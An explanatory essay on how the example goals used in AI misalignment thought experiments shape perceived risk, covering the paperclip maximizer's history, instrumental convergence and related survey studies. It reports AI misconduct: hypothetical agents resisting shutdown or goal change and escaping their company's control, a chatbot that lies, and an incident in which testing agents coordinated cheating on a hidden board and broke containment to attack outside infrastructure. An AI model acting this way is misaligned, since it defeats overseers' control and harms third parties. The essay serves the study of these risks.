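# How the choice of example goals affects perceptions of AI misalignment risk

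## Misalignment and the goals used to explain it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intend. Most of the worry concerns future systems that would outperform people at nearly everything. Nobody has built one yet, so writers explain the danger with imagined machines. In these stories, a machine pursues the goal it was given with enormous skill and causes an unintended disaster. The best-known goal is making paperclips, and others include curing cancer, proving a theorem, making people smile and winning a war.

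Stories about misaligned AI rest on much the same argument whichever goal the machine has, so in principle an author could pick any of them. Audiences may still react differently to, say, a machine that wrecks the world to make paperclips, which some people find silly, and one that wrecks it while looking for a cancer cure, which may be more upsetting or sound more like something a real company would build. Whether the choice of goal shifts people's judgement in this way is a question about psychology, but it needs some background on the argument.

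### What counts as misalignment

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes the alignment problem as making sure that artificial agents "want what we want them to want". An agent here is a system that has goals and beliefs about the world, and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals. An agent can "want" something in this sense without having feelings.

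Some authors define misalignment by a system's goals and others by its behaviour, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Under either definition, misalignment comes in degrees, and a little of it would surprise nobody. Thorstad's example of slight misalignment is a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. The famous stories are all about extreme misalignment, where the system's goals leave almost no room for human welfare.

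Researchers call it outer misalignment when a system goes wrong because its makers gave it the wrong goal, and inner misalignment when it goes wrong because training produced a different goal from the one they gave it. Thorstad describes a small case of inner misalignment in an agent trained to open chests with keys. The agent also came to treat collecting keys as a goal, and in surroundings full of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests.

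### The argument, using chess

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, made the case with a chess-playing machine, a goal he chose because it is easy to understand and "seems harmless". With two further steps that other authors supply, the argument runs like this:

1. A very capable agent has the goal of playing good chess.
2. More resources, such as computing power, would help it play better chess. So it has a reason to get more resources.
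3. If someone switches it off, it plays no chess. So it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
4. If someone changes its goal, it will play less chess. So it has a reason to resist that too.
5. Nothing in the goal mentions people. Their food, land and electricity matter to the agent only so far as they help or hinder chess.
6. If the agent becomes powerful enough to take what it can use, and taking it leads to better chess than cooperating does, then it takes it.

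No step in this argument requires the machine to hate anyone, break down or become conscious. Omohundro holds that the same reasoning covers almost any simple goal, with odd exceptions such as the goal of turning oneself off. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) had earlier called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them. The word can wrongly suggest an urge. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) compares these tendencies to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone feels an urge to do it, but people with all sorts of aims do, because not filing would get in the way of those aims.

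### The two theses behind it

Bostrom's paper gives the standard statements of two claims that hold the argument up.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis supports steps 1 and 5. A brilliant agent could care only about chess, and its intelligence would not by itself make it care about people. Some philosophers reject the thesis. Even if it is true, it establishes only what is possible, not which goals engineers will manage to build in. Bostrom suspects that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

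Steps 2 to 4 depend on instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These means include acquiring resources and staying switched on. Setting a modest target does not obviously prevent this behavior. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32 and keep acquiring resources for further checks, as long as it could do so without sacrificing anything it cared about.

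Neither thesis establishes step 6. According to Tarsney, the case for catastrophe also requires that aligning an agent be so hard that its builders cannot be confident, before releasing it, that they have trained out the unwanted tendencies. It further requires that a superhuman agent that values power be a catastrophic danger to humanity.

Thorstad thinks the leading arguments leave a gap because even if something would be useful for many goals, agents may not pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the argument that AI systems will resist being switched off. An argument for catastrophe also needs the assumption that the agent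 places no final value on things like human welfare, or that its other goals can outweigh them.

Much therefore depends on step 5, where the example goals differ most. Making paperclips has nothing to do with human welfare, but curing cancer does, so a listener may assume without noticing that a machine with that goal must care about patients. If listeners do make that assumption, some will stop following the argument in the cancer story at step 5, where the paperclip story is clearest.

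Tarsney defends part of the convergence claim, arguing that power is useful for most final goals. But he also proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they bring unless we know its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power, so the idea that the goal hardly matters is more accurate for the all-powerful machines in the stories than for weaker systems.

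### Swapping the goal

*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, sorts the usual example goals into morally neutral ones, like paperclips; things people value highly, like eliminating cancer; purely mathematical goals; and stand-ins for human welfare, like smiles. It separately mentions winning wars, as a goal with an emotional charge that paperclips lack. Steps 2 to 4 apply to all of these goals, since a machine pursuing any of them could use more resources and would fail if someone switched it off, but the story around those steps changes a good deal from goal to goal.

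| Goal | Worth of the goal | Who might build the system | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | Almost none, past a modest supply | A manufacturer, or nobody on purpose | Everyone, as a side effect |
| Proving a theorem | High to specialists, slight to most people | Mathematicians, AI companies | Everyone, including whoever asked for the proof |
| Curing cancer | Very high to nearly everyone | Hospitals, drug companies, governments | The people it was supposed to save |
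| Producing smiles | Borrowed from the happiness that smiles usually signal | Well-meaning designers | The people it was supposed to please |
| Winning a war | High to one side, hateful to the other | Armed forces | The enemy by design, then perhaps its own side |

The way the harm comes about also changes. In the paperclip story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a well-meaning team makes a serious mistake in designing the goal, and the machine converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. People die because they are in the way. The harm comes about the same way in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), where someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

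One popular version of that story used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, working with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs. People have now given an AI the goal from the thought experiment without causing the disaster it describes. That does not test the argument, which concerns a machine with overwhelming power and no other goals, but it could change how the story sounds. Some people will take the proof as a sign that such requests are safe. Others wonder whether it is the beginning of superintelligence, according to *AI just cracked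 the biggest maths problem of all time* (Euronews, 2026).

The cancer story usually has a different mechanism. Thorstad quotes a version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a superintelligent system reads the whole medical literature within hours and, within weeks, gives every living person tumours, because mass human trials are the fastest way to find a cure. The machine harms people deliberately, as a step in its research. The LessWrong entry has a cruder variant, in which a machine eliminates cancer by vaporizing all humans. This fulfils the goal as literally stated, so readers can follow the story without a theory about machines hoarding resources.

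Smiles are a similar example. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that treat those signs as their basic reward. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would end up covering the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, and repeated the objection in *Magical Categories* (2008). Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also make it recognize human expressions properly. They disagree about whether the machine's measure of happiness would keep matching actual happiness, a question that doesn't arise in the paperclip example.

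War has the longest history of the five. In January 1960, *Time* magazine printed a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines that play war games. If the rules for victory do not match what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) adds that people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after their criticism could have made a difference.

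Using war as an example also blurs the definition of misalignment. A military AI that destroys the enemy exactly as its makers ordered is not misaligned with its makers, however terrible the result. Bostrom distinguishes the danger of builders making a superintelligence serve only themselves from the danger of builders specifying its goal badly. Someone frightened by a war story may fear the weapon and its owners without having thought about misalignment at all.

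### How likely, and how bad

People who call a risk "big" can mean that it is likely or that it would be terrible. Bostrom (2002) breaks the size of a risk into probability, scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). Scope and intensity together make up severity. Perceived plausibility is how possible or likely a listener thinks an outcome is, and perceived severity is how bad they think it would be.

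Changing the example goal can change how plausible an AI catastrophe seems without changing how severe it seems. In a hypothetical case, a woman hears that a future AI might kill everyone while making paperclips, and she puts the chance at one in ten thousand. Later she hears that a future AI might kill everyone while searching for a cancer cure, and she puts the chance at one in a hundred because she can picture a laboratory buying such a machine. She rates both outcomes ten out of ten for badness, since everyone dies in each. If the cancer machine instead harmed only a few hundred patients in a reckless trial, she would probably find that even more likely and much less bad. A survey question about how worried she is about AI would combine her judgements of plausibility and severity into one answer.

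A reader can find planet-wide paperclip production absurd and still think that some misaligned system will probably do something dreadful. An example can help explain misalignment even if it is a poor forecast.

These judgements are distinct from the actual probability of a misalignment disaster. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom notes that later knowledge showed this was physically impossible, but that it still counted as a risk given what people knew at the time. The chance of a misalignment disaster likewise depends on what companies build and how they train it, and changing the example in an essay doesn't directly affect it.

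There is also no agreed estimate of the risk to check people's impressions against. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because aligning AI may not be so hard. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would take their instructions as literally as they do in the stories. He put Russell's scenario to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked if it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The reply was no, with the explanation that the point was to save lives and end suffering. A chatbot's account of what it would do is weak evidence about a far more powerful agent, but the exchange does count against versions of the story in which the machine simply fails to understand what "cure cancer" means.

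Researchers do not appear to have directly tested whether explaining misalignment with paperclips, rather than cancer or war, changes how likely the public and experts think it is, or how bad they expect it to be. The obvious test would tell the same story to randomly chosen groups and vary only the goal. This would be difficult to do well, because a new goal tends to bring a new builder, mechanism and victims. The available evidence comes from related work on how people judge other hazards, how the wording of a message changes views of AI risk, and what people believe machines can do, so it bears on the choice of goal only by inference.

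## Why paperclips were chosen and how the example was understood

The story of a machine called the paperclip maximizer dates from 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom both wrote about such a machine within five months of each other. Neither text explains why the machine makes paperclips. The explanation people now repeat, that the goal is dull and harmless and so doesn't distract readers from the reasoning, came later from the editors of a wiki. Yudkowsky has given a rather different account of what the paperclips were for.

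### Two texts from 2003

The earliest known mention of the paperclip example is in an email Yudkowsky sent on March 11, 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of future technology. He wrote that the kind of hostile AI that worried him would have none of the other qualities under discussion, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He already had a reply to the charge of stupidity, which was that this seems "stupid" to us only because we judge it with our full set of human values. He mentioned the paperclips in passing and gave no sign that he was introducing a new thought experiment.

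Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, that ran from July 28 to August 2, and it was on his website by August 5. He calls it a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". He first mentions paperclips in a list of ways a superintelligence might differ from us. It need not have humanlike motives, and its sole goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips. He mentions paperclips again as the result of a design mistake by well-meaning programmers, then describes a subtler mistake that leads to a "false utopia", which looks desirable to us now but lacks something essential to human flourishing.

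Yudkowsky's message is the older of the two by more than four months, but authors usually submit conference papers well before presenting them, so the dates don't settle who had the idea first. In February 2018 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris that, as far as he knew, the example was his. Five years later he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message that he remembered sending, about losing control of an AI's goals and ending up with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. There is no public record of anyone finding it. A forum user who had the AI model Claude search the old mailing-list archives also found nothing from before March 2003. Bostrom cites two of Yudkowsky's works on other points in his paper but credits nobody for the paperclips.

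An older version of LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* names Bostrom as the first to describe the machine. The edit history on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research, shows that editors later credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky "circa 2003", and then Yudkowsky's mailing-list post alone. The credit matters because the two men used paperclips to illustrate different mistakes, and people have since argued over which mistake the example is about.

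### A bad order or an accidental goal

In the best-known version, a factory owner tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and the AI takes the order to a harmful extreme. In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that this version is a misunderstanding and that people draw a false lesson from it. Neither of the 2003 passages includes a factory owner. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* does include a factory, where the AI manages production and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

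Yudkowsky said in a December 2018 tweet that he had intended a stranger scenario, in which the builders completely fail to control the AI's utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes. The AI ends up with a rule that looks random to humans. Under that rule, the best use of a gram of matter is to form it into tiny molecular structures that nobody asked for and that only happen to look like paperclips.

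Training could give an AI a goal that its developers did not intend. Suppose a company trains an AI to give answers that customers like. Training adjusts the system's internal settings until its answers score well. Any goal that leads to high-scoring answers will survive this process, even one that has little to do with customers. If the system later becomes powerful enough to satisfy that goal more easily in some other way, it may no longer need customers.

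Yudkowsky compares this to evolution in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a transcript of Harris's podcast published by Yudkowsky's research organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, but humans ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit goal of spreading genes. Yudkowsky also says of a paperclip machine, "People probably didn't build that on purpose."

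It is harder to tell whether Yudkowsky meant all this in 2003. Two months after the paperclip message, he wrote a long email, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), replying to Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist whose smile-recognizing machines he also criticized. In it he rejects the idea that "AIs just do what they're told". He warns that people who believe this will fight over who gets to give the orders, when the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". This is good evidence that his paperclip example was never about a foolish order. But he also writes that the scary part is someone getting the definitions wrong, which sounds closer to Bostrom's design mistake than to a goal that emerges from training. The terms "inner" and "outer" misalignment came into use years later, and the 2003 emails don't fit neatly under either.

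There are really three paperclip stories in circulation, and each invites a different reply from a sceptic.

| Version | Did anyone want paperclips? | What went wrong | The sceptic's easy reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory story | Yes, but not that many | The order had no sensible limit | Give it a better order |
| Bostrom's 2003 paper | He mentions nobody who did | The programmers designed the goal badly | Hire better programmers and test more |
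| Yudkowsky's later account | No | Training produced a goal nobody chose | Show that training really does this |

The first two stories describe outer misalignment, and the third describes inner misalignment. Someone who has only heard the factory story will probably think the problem is careless wording, which sounds fixable. They may then judge the risk to be small without having considered the version that worries Yudkowsky most, in which no wording would help. But the factory story requires fewer assumptions. It doesn't depend on a theory of how training goes wrong, and most people have seen a computer follow an instruction too literally.

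### Renaming the machine

By April 2023, LessWrong's editors had renamed the entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. In the renamed entry, the machine fills the universe with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". A historical note explains that many people thought the example was about an AI instructed to make paperclips, and had therefore drawn a lesson about outer misalignment. An early draft of the note said that the original lesson was about inner misalignment. Editors later changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that it was, which is more careful, given what Bostrom wrote in 2003.

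The new name, "squiggle maximizer", doesn't suggest a factory owner who asked for the product, because nobody would order squiggles. Its supporters also think a tiny, meaningless shape is a more realistic endpoint for a badly learned goal than a paperclip.

Several forum users objected. Some argued that the two machines illustrate different ideas, so one can't be a new name for the other, and that a phrase's origin does not decide what it means now. One called the change terrible because it relabelled old posts and removed from the record an idea that people had been discussing for years. Another defended the paperclip story as a way to teach newcomers, who do not need to believe that it will literally happen, and asked where anyone had argued that squiggles are a likelier outcome than paperclips or anything else. That question is fair, because even if training often produces unintended goals,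 it does not follow that some tiny, endlessly repeatable shape would best satisfy them.

Another user suggested explaining the idea with several different examples. A listener's mistaken inferences from one example would then conflict with the others, and what remained should be closer to the intended point. The user thought that endless repetition of "maximize paperclips" had helped spread the misunderstanding. Nobody seems to have tested that, but using several examples is at least as sensible a remedy as a new name, and it doesn't require agreement on what the paperclips originally meant.

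### The defence of a dull goal

The older LessWrong entry, written before the renaming, defends the choice of paperclips. It says the goal is used "for illustrative purposes because it is very unlikely to be implemented", and because it has little apparent danger or emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The entry doesn't explain why these qualities help, but presumably an unlikely and unemotional goal keeps people's attention on the reasoning.

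The claim that nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer seems right as a prediction about what companies will deliberately order, since a manufacturer wants only as many paperclips as it can sell. Bostrom's suspicion that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values doesn't contradict this, because a machine that is easy to build may still have no buyers. An unlikely project also has some advantages as an illustration. No existing company has to defend itself, and nobody gets drawn into a dispute about whether the work is worth the risk.

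But the premise that nobody would give a superintelligence an unlimited order for paperclips undermines the factory story, in which disaster requires somebody to do so. It doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's version, because there the goal arises without anyone choosing it. So the first part of the defence works well only for listeners who already understand the example in Yudkowsky's way, and by the wiki's own account, many people did not.

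The claim about emotion looks stronger. A 2016 article in *The Economist*, which Innovation Toronto reposted as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, began by remarking that as doomsday scenarios go, this one "does not sound terribly frightening". That is only one journalist's reaction, but it is the one the wiki's editors had in mind. The goal is dull, but the outcome is the death of everyone, and the mismatch can be funny. LessWrong users have joked about paperclip maximizers for years and often call the machine Clippy, after the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office. It would therefore be more accurate to say that paperclips evoke no hope or dread than that they evoke no feeling, and the humor may encourage people to take the subject less seriously.

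Then there is the unstated step, that a dull goal directs attention to the reasoning. Yudkowsky's own experience suggests that it does so for some people and not for others. In the conversation with Harris he describes two common first reactions. People who respect intelligence readily accept that a superintelligent machine would be powerful, but wonder why something so smart would just make paperclips. People who think of computers as lifeless tools find the endless paperclips perfectly natural and balk at the machine's power. For the first group the pointlessness of the goal is exactly what distracts them. (What lay people believe about intelligent machines and their goals is a research question in its own right.)

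Yudkowsky answers the first group with another invented case, in which a being from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would still harvest food, do scientific research and defend themselves against attack, because otherwise they would make fewer paperclips. An AI that values paperclips for their own sake could, he argues, be just as competent. He uses the case to get listeners to set aside why anyone would care about paperclips and consider only what competent pursuit of them involves. His need for a second story is evidence that the original paperclip example does not make this point on its own.

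Yudkowsky has also used another trivial goal, which is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular level. He chose this task because it is hard enough to force an AI to invent new biotechnology, yet raises no deep moral question. The task also has an obvious stopping point, but he argues that a superintelligence might still build fortresses around the strawberries and prevent anyone from switching it off, to make as certain as possible that the strawberries got onto the plate. The example is as emotionally neutral as paperclips, and it avoids the objection that the danger comes from asking for an unlimited quantity of something. It still doesn't explain why a laboratory would leave such an AI free to build fortresses.

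### The charge of silliness

In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), the programmer Jeff Kaufman wrote that people who did not think superintelligence should be a priority commonly asked him for an example of what could go wrong, and he didn't have a good one. He had never seen an example to which he could respond, "yes, I see how that could happen", and said they all "seem kind of silly". Critics could always ask why anyone would do such a thing, or why they wouldn't take some obvious precaution, and this made them much less willing to engage. He noted that for other threats to human survival, it is very easy to describe what could happen and how bad it would be.

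Paperclips were first on Kaufman's list, though he commented that he was pretty sure nobody had intended that example to be realistic. The rest of the list includes a machine that calculates digits of pi, but it is more informative because it also includes goals that people care about and companies pursue. In one example, an AI searching for a cure for Parkinson's disease damages the biosphere with its laboratories. In another, an AI designs a cancer drug that contains a delayed poison.

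The longest entry is a story by the blogger Tim Urban about a robot arm called Turry. A small startup trains it to handwrite as many advertising notes as it can, as neatly as possible. Against their own rules, the engineers connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry then covers the planet with stacks of notes reading "We love our customers". Turry has a believable maker with an ordinary commercial motive, and its goal is as trivial as paperclips. Kaufman put the story on the same list of silly examples.

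If medical goals and a plausible startup didn't make these stories believable to him, the choice of paperclips can't be the whole explanation. He thinks the problem is that the people in the stories fail to take precautions any reader can think of, and changing the goal doesn't fix that. But this is one person's judgement and his impression of his conversations, and the stories he compared differ in much more than their goals. Readers who know less about the subject might find the cancer story believable and the paperclip story absurd.

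The usual reply is that such scenarios are only illustrations, so an objection to the scenario does not refute the argument. *The Economist*'s writer called the scenario "apparently silly" but its point serious. Yudkowsky similarly told Harris that he does not claim there is a grand narrative in which paperclip maximizers feel right, and that we should ask what such systems would actually do, whichever story appeals to us. This reply is logically correct, but it doesn't help Kaufman much, because the people he was talking to wanted to know how a disaster could happen, and an admittedly unrealistic illustration does not show how. One commenter on LessWrong worried that people would examine the paperclip scenario, rightly dismiss it, and then wrongly dismiss the wider risk.

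Recent events also offer material for a better example. In August 2026, researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research investigated an incident during OpenAI's testing of its AI agents on a security benchmark. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible to solve by legitimate means. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorized message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds broke out of containment and used outside systems to attack the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was struck by how hard the agents worked to get better internet access because they reasoned that it might be generally useful. Passing a test is about as mundane a goal as making paperclips, but readers don't have to wonder why a company would build such agents, since a real company built these. However, the incident only illustrates the part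 of the argument about seeking resources. It fell far short of a catastrophe, and a sceptic can still doubt that more capable agents would cause one.

### A careful company in place of a paperclip factory

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares could choose new examples for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their September 2025 book for general readers. Its main story is about Sable, an AI that escapes the control of Galvanic, the fictional company that owns it.

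The book's website explains some of the authors' choices, apparently with objections like Kaufman's in mind. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* says that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might feel that the AI succeeded only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. So Galvanic uses AI supervisors and sets traps to catch misbehaviour, although the authors believe that the most reckless real companies would be much worse. They also slowed the plot down so that readers could follow it. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* says it would have been entirely plausible for Galvanic to tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and for the story to leap straight to superintelligence.

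Another of the book's invented AIs is a chatbot called Mink, discussed by Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*. In the passages quoted in *mink*, an entry in an index of the blog, Mink "really wants perfect optimized partners" and will lie about it. A chatbot company would be unlikely to ask for that, so Mink is much closer to Yudkowsky's account of the paperclips than the factory story is. The example also starts from a product that most readers have used.

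These choices make the builder more believable and the precautions harder to fault, and they make the story depend less on a foolish order. If readers find Sable more convincing than a paperclip machine, it will be difficult to tell which of these changes is responsible. Unlike the paperclip example, the story is long, taking up about a third of the book, and each added event is another thing a sceptical reader may disbelieve.

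### After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The other classic example of a trivial goal is proving the Riemann hypothesis. A widely used AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, with the idea that an AI trying to prove it might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists this scenario next to the paperclip maximizer. Both are cases of what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at our expense.

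Then, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced the proof he had found with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), from the news site MoveTheNeedle, reports that Alpöge has described guiding the search himself, from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude was helping him, and he could change direction or stop whenever he liked.

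Claude's proof shows that the problem could be solved without converting a planet into computers, and that asking an AI for a proof is not fatal in itself. Few people who used the example seriously meant to deny either point. They were making a claim about an agent that could seize enormous resources and had no reason to hold back. We cannot infer from Claude's success what it would do in that position, because the solar system would have been left intact whether the AI was unable or unwilling to take over the world.

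Yudkowsky took the news as a warning. He called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the announcement to a private company reporting that it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. Here the hypothesis is a measure of how capable the machines are, whereas in the old story it was a harmless goal that led to disaster. The hypothesis has a similar role in the 2025 book. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document from the makers of a video version, notes that the book's Sable could have solved it.

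The proof is striking evidence of AI capability. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that any more of them would be solved by the end of the year. Williams, who reports both forecasts, also gives a more modest interpretation, in which the intelligence needed for this proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and the same systems might struggle to plan a wedding. Under either interpretation, the proof is little evidence about whether an AI's goals will match ours.

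The paperclip example has probably become harder to use, because a writer must now explain how the imagined machine differs from the real one that helped with the proof.

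## Can a very intelligent machine have a pointless goal?

Some people object to the paperclip maximizer on the grounds that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to see that making paperclips is pointless. Yudkowsky told Sam Harris that people who respect intelligence tend to react this way. The objection has less force when the machine's goal is to cure cancer, since a wise machine might well have that goal. If many people share the objection, the choice of example goal probably affects how believable they find the takeover scenario.

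In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung makes a fair case for the objection before rejecting it. Someone who is better at reasoning and learning should, other things being equal, also be better at moral reasoning. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. If intelligence helped Einstein see what was wrong with Hitler, it ought to help a superintelligence see what is wrong with killing everyone to make paperclips. This is weak evidence, because many of those scientists were Jewish and had reasons to oppose Hitler that required no special insight. But the reasoning comes easily, and two psychologists have recently tested how common it is.

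### What people expect of a smarter machine

In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether ordinary people think about AI in line with the orthogonality thesis or expect a smarter machine to be more moral. They ran nine studies with a reported total of 3,895 mostly British participants, and preregistered all nine by recording their plans in advance.

In the first of their five main studies, 695 people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. The text said that experts had judged the AI or the man to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and asked readers to suppose that the experts were right. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI or the man to be. The definition of intelligence covered reasoning, knowledge and problem-solving but not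 kindness, yet participants expected the intelligent agents to be more moral than the unintelligent ones. The difference in intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in the morality ratings, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

In the second study, with 739 people, OmegaAI or Tom began with very little intelligence, and then a breakthrough in machine learning or, in Tom's case, a pill suddenly raised it to a superhuman level. Ratings of morality rose afterwards, by 0.9 points more for OmegaAI than for Tom. One might expect the reverse. Humans depend on cooperation, so there is some reason to think that a clever human will see the point of treating others well, and less reason to think that a machine will.

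These results might only show that people expect a clever machine to know a lot about morality, which is reasonable. Myers and Everett therefore split morality into two parts. Moral competence is knowing the norms, predicting which actions will turn out well or badly, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Moral motivation is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept that competence grows with intelligence, but they deny that motivation has to grow with it.

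In the remaining three studies, the researchers also switched to the definition of intelligence that Bostrom's argument requires. They told participants to think only about the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it had. By this definition, a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is one that is very good at getting paperclips.

Participants still expected the smarter agents to care more about morality. In a study of 353 people that compared high and low intelligence, intelligence accounted for 50% of the variation in ratings of moral competence and 16% of the variation in ratings of moral motivation. Another 362 people rated an agent before and after a jump from very low to superhuman intelligence. Ratings of moral motivation rose by an effect size d of 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for the human. The effect size d is the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation, and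 psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. In the last study, the researchers asked 365 people directly how such a jump would change the agent. Those who read about the AI expected increases in both its moral competence (d = 1.25) and its moral motivation (d = 0.92).

A machine with very low intelligence may seem unable to care about anything, so some of these increases could come from the low starting point. That can't be the whole explanation, because in two pilot studies the AI was initially comparable to current models and participants still rated it as more moral after it became smarter. Participants may also have assumed that responsible developers would make a powerful AI behave well. Myers and Everett doubt this because the stories mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence, but people can assume developers are involved even when a story doesn't mention them.

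The expectation is also reasonable as a description of today's AI. The moral judgements of more capable models tend to match human ones more closely. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training and note that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. People who attribute the agreement to intelligence itself will still predict it correctly for as long as companies keep doing the training, but they may see less need for that training.

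None of the nine studies mentioned paperclips or compared one goal with another, so they didn't test whether people who expect a smart machine to be caring will find a paperclip maximizer hard to believe. But inferring that they will is fairly straightforward, because participants expected a superhuman AI to be more motivated to help people, and a machine that would kill everyone for paperclips has no such motivation.

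### Smarter, but not consistently safer

Myers and Everett did not consistently find that people think a smarter AI is less dangerous, although this might be expected if people think a smarter AI is more moral.

| Study | The AI that participants read about | Expected danger from the smarter AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Future AI, in optimistic or pessimistic expert forecasts | Higher |
| Pilot B | An AI with high or low intelligence, judged by vaccine research | Lower |
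| Pilot C | A language model that quickly becomes smarter | Higher |
| Pilot D | An autonomous agent that quickly becomes smarter | Higher |
| Study 1a | An AI with very high or very low intelligence | No difference |
| Study 1b | An AI that goes from very low to superhuman intelligence | No reduction |
| Study 2a | An AI that is very good or very bad at achieving its goals | No difference |
| Study 2b | An AI that becomes far better at achieving its goals | Slightly lower |
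| Study 3 | The same, with direct questions about the change | Higher |

Both results in which the smarter AI seemed less dangerous are weak. In Study 2b the effect was small (d = -0.17), and Myers and Everett call the evidence for it weak. In Pilot B, the intelligent AI had shown its intelligence by making a breakthrough in vaccine research. The researchers worried that this example confused intelligence with benefit, so they used general descriptions of intelligence in the later studies.

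That flaw makes Pilot B the most interesting of the nine studies for choosing an example goal. It was the only one in which the AI had an obviously beneficial task, and one of only two in which being smarter made the AI seem safer. Perhaps people worried less because the machine was working on vaccines. But the pilot differed from the other studies in several ways, so this is only a hint. A proper test would describe two equally intelligent machines, one working on vaccines and the other on paperclips.

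Myers and Everett suggest that people fear a smarter machine more because it could do more harm, but also less because they assume it is better disposed towards them. In the last study, participants who expected a bigger increase in moral motivation also expected less danger, whereas expecting more moral competence made no reliable difference. When they were asked directly about a jump in an AI's intelligence, participants expected it to become both more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46).

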